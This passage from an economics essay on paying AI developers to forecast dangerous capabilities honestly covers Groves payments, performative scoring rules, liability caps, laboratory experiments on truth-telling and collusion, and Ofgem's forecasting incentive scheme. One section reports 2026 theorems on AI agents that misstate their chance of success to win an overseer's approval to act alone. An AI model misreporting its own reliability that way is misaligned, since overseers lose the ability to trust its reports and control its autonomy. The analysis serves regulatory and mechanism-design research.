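Cowgill's own contract works in a similar way. The firm gains 1 from expanding if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. It expands when the manager's stake and her forecast add up to at least 1, and she pays 1 if demand then turns out low. Her expected gain from expanding is her stake plus her forecast minus 1, so she wants the firm to expand exactly when it does. The contract isn't efficient, because the firm maximises its own profit. If her stake is 0.2 and her forecast is 0.5, expanding would create an average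 combined gain of 0.2 for her and the firm, but the firm turns it down.

This theorem covers companies, and a regulator facing one developer fits the model fairly well. Cowgill also finds that when the range of possible stakes is small, narrowing it to an eighth of its width reduces the value of observing the stake only to about a quarter of what it was. So a regulator that cares about how much it pays out can't assume that a small conflict of interest is cheap to handle.

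### Forecasts that change the event

A proper scoring rule also assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the outcome. Capability forecasts violate it because they are meant to change what developers and regulators do.

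The regulator could ask for a forecast under each level of safeguards and score only the one for the level it chooses, but then the other forecast is never tested. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a crossing at 0.15 under light safeguards and 0.01 under strict ones. Light safeguards are better, with an expected harm of 7.5 against a total cost of 10.5 for strict ones. But with a scale of 250, an honest developer expects to lose about 32 on the light forecast and 2.5 on the strict one, because near-certain events are easier to predict. It would rather bear the extra 10 in costs under strict safeguards, so it would claim a high chance of crossing under light ones, knowing that nobody will check. The Groves payment avoids this because the developer pays for harm, not for how hard the outcome is to predict.

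Researchers have proposed several ways to fix the score. In one, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits to Chen and colleagues, the decision maker chooses at random, with some chance of every action, and scales up the score for unlikely choices. If the regulator took the worse decision 1% of the time, it would have to multiply the score by 100 on those occasions. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes a zero-sum contest between forecasters. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable outcome, because doing so improves the rival's score as well. The contest needs a rival who can recognise a false forecast, and few outsiders could do that for an unreleased model.

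A forecast can also change the event directly. For example, a high forecast might make a company's staff more careful, so that the chance of a crossing is 0.4 − 0.5*r* when the developer reports *r*. A report of 0.267 would then be accurate once made. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a report a fixed point. But the developer's expected quadratic score is best when it reports 0.325, even though it believes the chance is then only 0.24. Overstating the danger improves the score because it makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict.

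For events with two outcomes and limited influence, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is a problem for a regulator that wants to know which of several tiers an AI model will reach. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a theoretical model with audits.

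### A developer that cannot pay

Under the Groves payment, a company owes 50 for a crossing. If it can pay only 20, because the law caps its liability or it has no more money, light safeguards cost it 20*p* on average and strict ones still cost 10, so it prefers light safeguards up to *p* = 0.5. Every company with *p* between 0.2 and 0.5 understates its forecast, and at 0.4 the public suffers an expected harm of 20 to save the company 10. If the most a company could pay were less than 10, it would never choose strict safeguards.

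An advance fee can restore the threshold. The regulator could charge 7.5 in advance for light safeguards and a further 12.5 after a crossing, which keeps the total within 20. Light safeguards then cost 7.5 + 12.5*p*, which equals 10 at *p* = 0.2.

The fee has drawbacks. A developer whose model isn't dangerous still pays 7.5. The regulator must now also know what strict safeguards cost. If the true cost is 15, the developer should accept them when the probability of danger is above 0.3 but will refuse them until it reaches 0.6. The fee also weakens the incentive to be honest, because a developer at 0.3 now loses 1.25 by lying, down from 5.

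### Investors who like a high forecast

Suppose a forecast above 0.2 adds 5 to the value of the company's shares. A developer whose true estimate is 0.15 expects a payoff of −7.5 if it reports that estimate. If it exaggerates, it pays 10 for strict safeguards and gains 5 from investors, so its payoff is −5. Developers whose true estimates are between 0.1 and 0.2 therefore overstate them.

The regulator could follow Boutilier and charge 5 for a high forecast, but it would have to separate the forecast's effect on the share price from everything else that moved the price. Keeping the forecast secret would help only if investors couldn't infer it from the safeguards. The regulator also shouldn't simply count the 5 as a benefit of strict safeguards, because if exaggeration misled the people who bought the shares, their loss offsets the sellers' gain.

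An outside gain of *k* shifts the threshold by *k*/50, so its effect depends on its size relative to the harm. If the company had to pay for a very large harm, the share price would hardly matter. Capping liability at 20 raises the threshold to 0.5, and a gain of 5 from investors then lowers it to 0.25, closer to the correct 0.2. The two biases partly offset each other here, but a regulator could hardly count on that.

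### Making the forecast come true

Under the quadratic score, a developer can gain by causing a crossing as well as by holding one back. With a scale of 250, a developer that has forecast a 0.9 probability of crossing pays 2.5 if it crosses and 202.5 if it doesn't, so crossing saves it 200. Wüthrich and colleagues describe a milder case from earlier work by Shi and colleagues, in which an employee predicts that software will ship late and then sabotages the schedule. Shi and colleagues show that with *n* forecasters, removing such temptations can require paying up to *n* times as much.

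The Groves payment never rewards a crossing, but it depends on recorded crossings, which a developer may control more easily than real ones. Suppose the regulator settles accounts on 31 December and the developer can delay a crossing until January at a cost of 3. A developer with *p* = 0.4 can then forecast a low probability, get light safeguards and expect to pay only 1.2. Its forecast will look accurate, and the public will suffer the same harm a few weeks later. Leaving the account open until the harm occurs would prevent this, but would mean a longer wait.

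A developer's control over testing has a similar effect. Raising the charge makes up for crossings that the tests miss only if the miss rate is fixed, and a developer that controls the tests would respond to a higher charge by making them miss more crossings.

### When nobody is left to pay or collect

A disaster might destroy the company, the regulator and the courts. The company would then never pay, so a charge due after the disaster could not affect its forecast, however large the charge was. *Joint Scoring Rules* raises the related worry that rewarding an expert in proportion to how well the decision turns out can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's ability to report honestly. The people running the company would have their own reasons to avoid such a disaster, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss.

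Insurance helps when the harm is more than the company can pay but not more than an insurer can. In the capped example, an insurer could cover the missing 30. If it charged 30*p* for this, the developer would again face an expected cost of 50*p* and would report honestly. But to set that price, the insurer would have to know *p*, which is what the regulator was trying to find out. If it instead charged every developer 3, light safeguards would have an expected cost of 3 + 20*p*, and developers with *p* between 0.2 and 0.35 would still understate it. Insurance therefore passes the forecasting problem to the insurer without solving it, though an insurer may be better than a regulator at inspecting companies and has its own money at risk.

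A bond is money that the developer deposits beforehand and gets back if nothing goes wrong. It stops the company from paying that money out to shareholders before the harm occurs. It doesn't make the company richer, so a developer with assets of 20 would have to borrow 30 to post a bond of 50, and the lender would then face the same problem as the insurer. If nobody survives, the owners lose only the chance to have spent the money beforehand.

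The more promising reply is to charge for smaller events that people can survive and measure. If one serious security failure in a hundred leads to a disaster costing 5,000, charging 50 for each failure gives the developer the same expected bill as charging 5,000 for each disaster. This works only if the regulator knows the ratio and the ratio holds once the developer has a reason to change it. A developer could lower its bill by preventing the failures on the regulator's list without making disasters any less likely.

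In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose paying forecasters to predict an early measurement of this kind. The decision maker has a private signal about which action will succeed. She asks experts to predict the signal, pays them using a proper scoring rule and then decides, so the payment doesn't depend on what she chooses or how it turns out. An AI regulator could similarly run a confidential test and pay developers for predicting the result. However, the experts in this model don't care which action the decision maker takes, whereas a developer that wanted light safeguards could still skew its prediction to get them.

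### Developers that dislike risk

The Groves proof assumed that players care only about expected money. To a risk-averse developer, light safeguards risk a loss of 50, while strict ones bring a certain loss of 10. Suppose a developer would pay 31 to escape an even chance of losing 50, and its attitude to risk has the exponential form common in economics. It will then prefer strict safeguards whenever *p* exceeds about 0.13, so it will overstate beliefs between 0.13 and 0.2.

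Scoring rules have the same problem. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who gives a project a 0.75 chance of success and receives 100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²], where *r* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

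Their Theorem 3.1 covers an agent with exponential preferences and a known degree of risk aversion, θ. It replaces each payment *s* with e^(−θ*s*), which measures how much the agent minds receiving only *s*. A rule makes honesty optimal if and only if these transformed payments trace the tangent lines of a positive concave function, whereas ordinary proper scores trace those of a convex one. The same adjustment works for the safeguards, where reducing the charge for a crossing from 50 to about 37 would make the cautious developer switch at exactly 0.2.

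If the regulator doesn't know θ, it can do much less. Theorem 3.3 describes the rules for a two-outcome event that work for every degree of risk aversion. Except for reports of complete certainty, these rules either ignore the report or pay a fixed higher amount when the outcome reported as more likely occurs. The regulator can learn whether the developer's belief is above or below one half, but in the running example it needs to know whether the belief is above or below 0.2. Liu and Saona note that earlier work avoids this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.

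The theorems assume a generic analyst with no interest in the decision. They could apply to a person, a company or an AI system with preferences of this form, but they don't address the conflict over safeguards. It is also unclear how cautious AI companies are. Limited liability tends to make them less cautious, since a company that can't pay for the worst outcome has less reason to avoid it.

### Good decisions from dishonest forecasts

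Two other papers from 2026 cover the case where the overseer can score a report and approve or refuse an action, but can't charge for approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) is mainly about AI agents. An agent states its chance of succeeding at a task, a strictly proper score rewards it for accuracy, and an overseer uses the stated chance to decide whether the agent may act alone.

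Under Lovén and Tarkoma's impossibility theorem, 3.2, an agent that also gains from approval can't be both honest and rational. The theorem assumes that the score is smooth, that the approval reward is smooth but nonlinear in the report, and that, for a non-negligible share of agents, the reward is rising or falling at the honest report. The score is flat at that point, so a tiny lie barely lowers it, while the gain in approval grows in proportion to the lie. Lovén and Tarkoma credit the core of this argument to Boutilier and others.

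They add that the overseer creates the conflict by deciding well. A linear approval rule would do little harm under the quadratic score, because away from the extremes every agent would inflate its report by the same amount, which the overseer could subtract. But Theorem 4.2 shows that a linear rule is never the best one when the score is strong enough, relative to the value of approval, to make perfect sorting possible. The best rule must separate good agents from bad ones sharply, which gives agents near the boundary a reason to lie.

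Theorem 4.5 shows how an overseer can make correct decisions even when some agents misreport. If it knows how much agents value approval relative to accuracy, it can raise the threshold for approval until only agents that deserve approval gain by misreporting to meet it. In the running example, low forecasts earn light safeguards, so the regulator has to lower the threshold. With a scale of 1,000, it would impose strict safeguards above 0.1 instead of 0.2. A developer that believes 0.2 would lose 1,000 × 0.1², or 10, by reporting 0.1, which is exactly what strict safeguards cost. Developers with beliefs below 0.2 therefore get light safeguards, and those with beliefs above it report honestly and get strict ones. No finite scale makes every forecast honest, but a scale of 250 is enough to make every decision correct. A smaller scale would require a threshold below zero.

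The forecasts become less accurate. Every developer whose honest forecast is between 0.1 and 0.2 reports 0.1, and at a scale of 250 every developer below 0.2 reports zero. As with the simple Groves payment, the regulator makes the right decision but cannot use the forecasts for anything else.

Lovén and Tarkoma also show that truthful reporting is optimal again if the overseer can charge an agent exactly what approval is worth to the agent. They doubt that this is possible for an AI agent that has no budget and whose rewards were fixed in training. A company has a budget, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to a regulator that can charge for light safeguards and knows what they are worth to the company. Lovén and Tarkoma apply their impossibility theorem, but not their sorting results, to one kind of business, marketplace operators who might tamper with bids. They don't discuss companies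 forecasting their own technology.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) deals only with AI agents. An agent that always picks the most useful action can't both report its true chance of success and win approval every time (Theorem 27). Theorem 28 restates this as a three-way conflict between being as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous. Both theorems assume a strictly proper score and some tasks where the most useful action's true chance of success is too low to win approval. An agent can achieve any two of the three if the approval threshold is sharp and every task also has a safer action that would pass.

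Under the quadratic score, an agent in this model exaggerates when the value of approval exceeds the weight on accuracy times the squared distance to the threshold. The same calculation showed that a developer at 0.4 needed a scale of 250. Lovén and colleagues also find that halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of outcomes an overseer needs to detect it, so small lies are as hard to catch as they are with the frequency test for repeated forecasts. They explicitly exclude Groves mechanisms because their overseer can't use payments to change what approval is worth.

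## Laboratory experiments: do people tell the truth when the rule rewards it?

The proofs assume that players work out which report pays best and then make it. An experimenter can check this by telling participants a number, asking them to report it under some payment rule, and counting the false reports. None of the experiments below tests Mezzetti's whole mechanism, but each tests something his proof depends on. Players have to understand the rule and care about the money they would lose by lying, stay honest when lying wouldn't reduce their payment, and trust their rivals to be honest too.

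### Lies that cost nothing

The simplest Groves rule for a public decision is the pivotal mechanism. Suppose a group is deciding whether to build a park. Members report what the park would be worth to them, using a negative number if they don't want it, and the group builds it if the total is positive. A member whose report changes the outcome pays the amount the others lose from the change, and nobody else pays. Under this rule, reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for every member.

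It is often hard to see why truth is the best strategy, though. If the park is worth 8 to Ann and the other reports add up to −5, she gets it by reporting 8, pays 5 and comes out 3 ahead, but she would do equally well by reporting 6 or 80. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) point out that in any situation some lie does as well as the truth, and they argue that this makes it difficult for participants to recognise truth as the best strategy. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran simple direct tests of the rule and found that the failure to get true values was "much more expensive than we had expected". They did not determine why participants misreported. In both experiments, participants reported their true values no more than about half the time.

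In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) tested whether people failed to tell the truth because they could tell lies that didn't reduce their payoff. They compared two rules that make truth a dominant strategy, one with many Nash equilibria (combinations of reports from which nobody gains by changing only their own report) and one with a single equilibrium. Participants chose the dominant strategy clearly more often under the rule with a single equilibrium.

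The extra equilibria can lead to bad decisions. Suppose Ann values the park at 8 and Bob at −5, so they should build it. If Ann reports 1 and Bob reports −20, they don't. To reverse that, Ann would have to report more than 20 and pay 20 for a park worth 8 to her. Bob pays 1 for blocking it, which is better for him than losing 5. Neither gains by changing their report, so these false reports are an equilibrium even though they produce the wrong decision.

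False reports don't always lead to a bad decision, however. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* compares the pivotal rule with letting people contribute what they like, in groups where everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Groups using the pivotal rule made better decisions about whether to go ahead, but voluntary contributions did better on overall efficiency and on leaving nobody worse off for taking part.

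Developers under the simple Groves payment would be in much the same position as Ann, since every report on the same side of the threshold earns the same payment. A false report on the same side as the truth still leads to the right decision when there is only one developer, but when there are several, the regulator combines their reports, so one developer's exaggeration can change what the others' reports lead to without lowering its own payment.

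### Divisions that report to a headquarters

Some accounting researchers have tested Groves payments in a simulated company. Headquarters has a limited resource to share out, and each division manager privately knows how productively the division could use it. A regulator that relies on developers' own reports is in a similar position to headquarters. In an early experiment by Waller and Bishop (1990), 48% of reports were truthful, 33% were overstatements and 19% were understatements, according to *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006). Managers were still more honest under Groves payments than when they were paid on their own division's profit, which rewards them for exaggerating to get more of the resource. Waller and Bishop blamed part of the dishonesty on how hard the Groves rule is to understand.

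Arnold and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 198 students and employees of a German technical university. Each participant managed a division whose productivity changed every round, ranging from 1.4 to 2.1. After 12 practice rounds against a computer, participants played ten paid rounds with one anonymous partner. They earned about €12 on average, plus €10 for showing up.

Under the Groves rule, a manager received 10% of the division's actual profit plus 10% of the profit that the partner's report implied. Under profit sharing, both managers received 10% of the two divisions' actual combined profit. In some versions, partners could chat anonymously before each report. In one, the experimenters also audited a tenth of the managers each round, and a manager caught lying lost that round's pay. The last column of the table shows how much less headquarters earned, on average, than it would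 have with honest reports, in points per pair per round. Seven points were worth €1.

| Payment rule | Truthful reports | Loss to headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, no chat | 44% | 3.03 |
| Groves, chat | 22% | 4.15 |
| Groves, chat and audits | 64% | 2.04 |
| Profit sharing, no chat | 49% | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing, chat | 73% | 0.63 |

Without chat, overstatement under the Groves mechanism seems to have come mostly from confusion. Only 63% of these participants correctly said afterwards that truth was the best reply to a known report. Those who thought overstating was best overstated by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for those who gave the right answer.

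The incentive to tell the truth was also tiny. A manager with a productivity of 1.8 whose partner reported 1.8 earned 8.4 points for any report from 1.5 to 2.1. Whatever the partner reported, the worst possible lie cost that manager 1.2 points, or about 17 cents. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what people do when honesty pays well.

### What happened when the managers could talk

Chat led managers to lie in a different way, by agreeing to overstate their productivity. If both had a productivity of 1.8 and both claimed 2.1, each earned 10.2 points instead of 8.4, at headquarters' expense. A manager who made this agreement and then told the truth would have earned 10.8, so in theory the agreement should have failed. But participants kept their agreements about 95% of the time, and they didn't start cheating each other in the final rounds, when they had no future cooperation to protect.

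In this experiment, participants who knew that telling the truth was best for them individually still overstated by 0.22 on average, about as much as those who thought overstating was best.

In this example, a manager gave up only 0.6 points, or 9 cents, by keeping the agreement. Audits raised that loss to about 23 cents. With a one-in-ten chance of losing the round's pay, a manager who kept the agreement expected 9.18 points, while one who broke it by telling the truth would have earned 10.8. Participants still kept 94% of their agreements to lie, though the audits reduced how often they made them.

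This is discouraging for Mezzetti's second report. The students kept their agreements even though they gave up 9 cents by doing so. Two companies that agree to add *K* to the values they report would give up nothing by keeping their agreement, so they wouldn't have the students' temptation to break it.

A forecast would also be harder to audit. The experimenters knew each manager's true productivity and could compare it with the report. A regulator could search a developer's internal documents for a different number, but a company that expected a search could avoid writing one down.

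### The closest match is the profit-sharing version

The rule Arnold and colleagues call the Groves mechanism bases payments on the partner's forecast. Mezzetti's rule bases them on realised values, so each player in effect receives the whole group's total, plus or minus an amount it cannot affect. Profit sharing pays a fixed fraction of the same total. If a regulator could measure everyone's realised value itself, the incentives under Mezzetti's rule would therefore resemble those under profit sharing.

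The equilibrium is similar too. Headquarters divided the resource according to the difference between the two reports, so a manager who expected the partner to overstate by 0.1 did best to overstate by 0.1 as well, and telling the truth was best only if the partner did the same. Without chat, the partners' reports were both true or off by the same amount in just 30% of cases. Nearly half of all reports were within 0.1 of the truth but had a different error from the partner's. When the errors did match, both reports were usually honest, which suggests that people treat truth as the natural point on which to coordinate.

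Chat helped under profit sharing because managers could raise their pay only by getting the resource to the right place, not by inflating a number. Efficient combinations of reports rose from 30% to 75% of cases, and headquarters' loss halved. With chat, profit sharing left headquarters better off than any version of the Groves rule did. When neither rule included chat, profit sharing's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

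So letting companies talk may help them coordinate on honest forecasts if the regulator measures the outcome, but if they report it themselves, they can use the same conversation to agree on *K*. This gives outside measurement only limited laboratory support, because the experimenters' computer knew every profit exactly and each manager's productivity affected only that manager's own division.

### When people can see the incentives

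Experiments on scoring rules test whether people report probabilities truthfully. Rewarding forecasters with chances to win a fixed prize should, in theory, make honesty optimal however cautious they are. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the leading rule of this kind, the binarized scoring rule, on students in Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each main version of the experiment.

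A computer picked a red urn or a blue one. The experimenters told participants the probability of red, for example 0.8, and then asked them to report it. A participant who answered *q* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. The overall chance of winning is 1 minus the expected quadratic loss, so an honest answer again gives the best chance, and a small lie again lowers it only slightly. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest answer wins 84% of the time and an answer of 0.7 wins 83% of the time, so the lie costs 8 cents on average.

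Danz and colleagues told everyone that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for any answer they considered. In this group, 41.5% of answers were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that saw no numbers. The gap was wider when the true probability was not 0.5, at 52.8% against 20.3%. If the incentives worked as intended, the group that saw the chances should have been more honest.

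The false answers in the informed group leaned towards 0.5, perhaps because of the numbers participants saw on the screen. When the true probability of the red urn is 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. That looks like worthwhile insurance to anyone who doesn't weight the two changes by how likely each urn is.

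Some people did seem to have this trouble. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning cut false answers about probabilities other than 0.5 from 52.8% to 39.8%, and the lean towards the middle disappeared. In another version, participants saw no numbers in advance but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their rate of false answers started at 21.7%, the same as the uninformed group's, and rose to 34.2% by the end.

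Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting task. They offered 162 participants a list of paired lottery tickets with the same chances of winning as in that task, and told them how likely each ticket in a pair was to count. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. So the problem is at least partly how people respond to the incentives.

As with the binarized rule, information about the quadratic score increased false answers, from 25.6% to 39.2% in an online version. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found an effect in the same direction for another common payment rule and attributed it to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review by the Pittsburgh researchers, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

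A regulator could not copy the version that worked best, in which participants saw no numbers, because a company would have its lawyers read the payment rule before submitting anything. Only one of the 60 participants in that version asked to see the rule afterwards.

A lean towards the middle would matter for rare dangers. A developer that believes its chance of crossing is 0.1 but reports 0.25 would trigger strict safeguards in the running example, without meaning to mislead anyone. The lean would also make developers look more alike than they are. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of competition, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women of winning a tournament if participants weren't shown the numbers behind the scoring rule. When they were shown the numbers, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

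Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision, such as whether a belief is above or below a cutoff, because the penalty for a wrong answer can then be larger. The simple Groves payment already works somewhat like this. The lower precision is a drawback for a regulator that wants the number, but people may find the question easier to answer honestly.

### Fines and revenge

Mezzetti's "shoot the liar" scheme relies on a large fine that honest players never pay. Economists have tested this idea in another multi-stage mechanism, which John Moore and Rafael Repullo designed for cases where a buyer and seller both know what a good is worth but a court does not.

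In a made-up example, the good is worth 70 to the buyer, who claims it is worth only 20 in order to pay less. The seller can challenge the claim. If the seller does, the buyer pays a large fine and is offered the good for 40. A buyer who values it at 70 should accept, which exposes the lie. If the buyer refuses, as one who valued it at 20 would, the seller pays a fine for a false challenge. A buyer who foresees this tells the truth from the start, so nobody pays a fine.

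*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) found that the mechanism failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew the value perfectly. Many of the lies came from participants with pessimistic beliefs about the other side, so the failure was partly due to distrust.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, identify another cause. Large fines provoke people to retaliate, even against a justified challenge. In the invented example, an angry buyer could refuse the offer of 40, giving up a gain of 30 so that the seller has to pay a fine too. A seller who expects this won't risk a challenge, so the buyer can lie safely. Fehr and colleagues added reciprocity, the desire to return good for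 good and harm for harm, to the theory and used it to design a new mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling. So multi-stage rules can work in a laboratory if the designer allows for how people react to being punished.

Retaliation would be easier under "shoot the liar", where the winner can trigger the fine at no cost to itself. The new mechanism may not work for AI forecasts either, because it comes from a setting where both sides can see the value in dispute, whereas developers can't see one another's unreleased results.

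### Would a company do better than a student?

A company would have more reason than the students to work out the best report, and more help in doing so. The students often had only 8 or 17 cents at stake. In the earlier example with a €10 million quadratic charge, even a fairly small lie cost €121,000 on average, enough to pay somebody to do the calculation properly. Danz and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking lied less when they had the calculator, but that scores made no difference to how often people lied without it. That fits the idea that skilled people with good tools behave more as the theory predicts. Advisers would probably remove much of the confusion and most of the accidental drift towards 0.5.

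However, advice would do nothing about indifference. Even if all the payments were multiplied by a million, a participant would still lose no money by making a false second report. A company may also have a commercial reason to use that freedom against a rival, whereas a student would do so only out of anger.

Collusion could well be worse among companies than among the students. The managers who understood the Groves rule still joined in, and a company's advisers would quickly spot the gain from adding *K* to each other's values. Competition law, which the students didn't face, might deter companies from agreeing to do this. Preventing communication could also help. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* reports little collusion among participants who couldn't talk, even though everyone knew everyone's preferences and one side had a simple way to cheat. But the signatories of the European code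 already meet in a taskforce, and they are so few that a regulator couldn't realistically keep them apart.

There is also some evidence from companies' own choices. Companies have long wanted honest budgets from their divisions, can hire any adviser they like, and can check a division's profits far more easily than a regulator can check a dangerous capability. Yet Arnold and colleagues note that companies don't pay managers by the Groves rule in practice, and they suggest that collusion is part of the reason.

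## British regulators that paid companies for honest forecasts

Companies may avoid Groves payments for their own managers, but British regulators have paid companies to forecast honestly. From 2004, the energy regulator Ofgem ran a scheme, the Information Quality Incentive, for the companies that own the electricity and gas networks. Each company forecast its spending over the coming years, and Ofgem settled the payment once it knew what the company had spent. Ofgem decided in 2019 to drop the scheme.

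The scheme has the same order of play as Mezzetti's mechanism, but it doesn't use Groves payments. A company's payment depended on its own forecast, its own spending and Ofgem's estimate of its costs, not on what a decision was worth to anyone else. Economists call this menu regulation because the regulator writes a list of contracts and the company chooses one through its forecast. The scheme tests whether real companies forecast honestly when they know their payment will depend on the outcome, but it can't show whether they would report honestly on their rivals' payments.

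### How the menu worked

A network company has no competitors in its area, so Ofgem decides how much the company may charge. Ofgem sets it a spending allowance for each price control, a period of several years. The company and its customers share any saving or overspend against that allowance. The company knows more than Ofgem about what the work will cost, so it has a reason to ask for too much.

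Under the menu, the company's forecast determined its allowance, its share of any saving or overspend, and a lump sum. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reproduces the table for transmission networks, the long-distance lines and pipes. The extract below is in millions of pounds, for a company whose costs Ofgem itself estimates at £100 million.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
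|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
| Company's share | 50% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Lump sum | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 |
| Result if it spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Result if it spends 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 |

A company that forecasts 110 and spends 110 exceeds its allowance by 7.5. It bears 47.5% of that, or 3.56, and receives the lump sum of 1.19, so it loses 2.38 overall. If it had forecast 100 or 120 and still spent 110, it would have lost 2.50. In every row, the company does best when its forecast matches its spending.

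The allowance rises by 2.5 for every 10 added to the forecast, but this doesn't reward exaggeration, because the lump sum falls by enough to cancel the gain. Ofgem showed that a table with a fixed allowance of 100 would give exactly the same results, and suggested dropping the rising allowance because it confused people.

The whole table follows a simple formula. A company that forecasts *F* and spends *C* receives what an accurate forecast would have earned it, minus

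0.00125 × (*F* − *C*)².

This is the quadratic score on another scale. A company that is unsure what it will spend, and cares only about how much money it can expect to make, does best to forecast the probability-weighted average of the amounts it might spend.

The menu also avoids a fault of the plain quadratic score, which can reward a forecaster for making a bad forecast come true. A company that forecasts 120 gets 2.00 if it spends 100 and −7.00 if it spends 120, so it never gains by wasting money to match its forecast.

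### An eighth of 1%

The penalty for a wrong forecast was very small. A company that misstated its costs by 10% of the baseline, which was Ofgem's own estimate of the company's costs, lost about an eighth of 1% of that baseline. With a £1 billion baseline, it could overstate its costs by £100 million and lose only about £1.25 million. The penalties in the table for local gas networks were even smaller. In Ofgem's example, a gas company that spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million by forecasting £105 million.

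In 2018 Ofgem considered a stronger table, under which a company that spent 110 would get −4.0 if it had forecast 110 and −4.5 if it had forecast 100 or 120. The ten-point misstatement would cost the company 0.5, four times as much as before.

Strengthening the penalty means making the company's share of savings fall faster as its forecast rises. A misstatement costs the company half its size multiplied by the change in the share. In the original table, overstating by ten points lowers the share by 2.5 percentage points, so it costs half of 10 × 0.025, or 0.125. In the stronger table, the same overstatement lowers the share by ten percentage points and costs 0.5. But a company that honestly forecast 130 would keep only 20p of each pound it saved under the stronger table, so it would have little reason to look for savings.

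A regulator could write the same kind of menu for capability forecasts. A developer that forecasts a probability *r* of crossing a dangerous threshold might pay 25*r*² in advance and another 50(1 − *r*) if it crosses. If it believes the probability is 0.4, reporting 0.2 instead raises its expected payment by 1. As with any proper score, these payments keep the developer honest only if a lower forecast brings no other benefit, such as lighter safeguards. Under Ofgem's menu, a company's forecast could also influence the baseline.

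### Forecasts well above spending

By 2018 Ofgem could compare the forecasts for its first set of eight-year price controls with what companies then expected to spend. Slides for a March workshop on Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) put the forecasts about 18% too high overall, 22% too high for local gas networks and 14% too high for local electricity networks.

Ofgem settled early, and on generous terms, with companies that submitted especially good plans. A chart in the September slides separates these "fast-track" companies from the rest. The 14% for electricity distribution covers companies that missed the fast track. The fast-tracked ones were only about 1% too high, which brings the sector average down to 10%. The chart appears to put electricity transmission at 20% and gas transmission, which has a single company, at 3%.

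These figures compare forecasts with the companies' own updated expectations from 2016/17, not with final costs, because the price controls still had years to run. Gas distribution had the weakest table and a large gap, while electricity distribution had the strongest table and a smaller gap. This would be expected if the payments mattered, but gas transmission had the smallest gap with a table of middling strength, and the sectors differ in many other ways.

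Ofgem estimated that accurate forecasts would have earned the gas distribution companies about £45 million more and the electricity distribution companies about £100 million more. The electricity figure is only about a quarter of 1% of the £41.6 billion in base revenue for that price control. The companies had little to lose by being inaccurate, like the laboratory students who had a few cents at stake.

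The fast track's apparent success is hard to interpret because Ofgem chose those companies for the quality of their plans, and they may already have been better forecasters. *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which Ofgem commissioned from the consultancy CEPA, found that the fast track had probably benefited customers in electricity distribution, where companies are comparable enough to compete. CEPA could not establish a benefit in transmission or gas. Ofgem later ruled out early settlement in those sectors, partly because a few owners dominated them. A competition to submit the best forecast might have the same problem with a handful of AI developers whose models are very different.

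### Inflated forecasts or real savings

The argument over what such gaps mean began a decade earlier, in 2008. Frontier Economics, a consultancy working for one network owner, pointed out that electricity companies had spent 18% less than their capital allowances in the first two years of a five-year price control, and saw this as a sign that the incentive wasn't working properly. Shuttleworth (2008) replied in *IQI Reviewed* on behalf of another owner, EDF Energy.

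Shuttleworth argued that two years were too few to judge. The companies would be back on budget if they overspent by 12% in the remaining three years, and some had planned to increase their spending gradually before Ofgem spread the allowances more evenly across the years. Prices could also have been unusually low, or the companies might have become more efficient. Because the menu paid most for accurate forecasts, an underspend was not evidence that any company had deliberately inflated its forecast.

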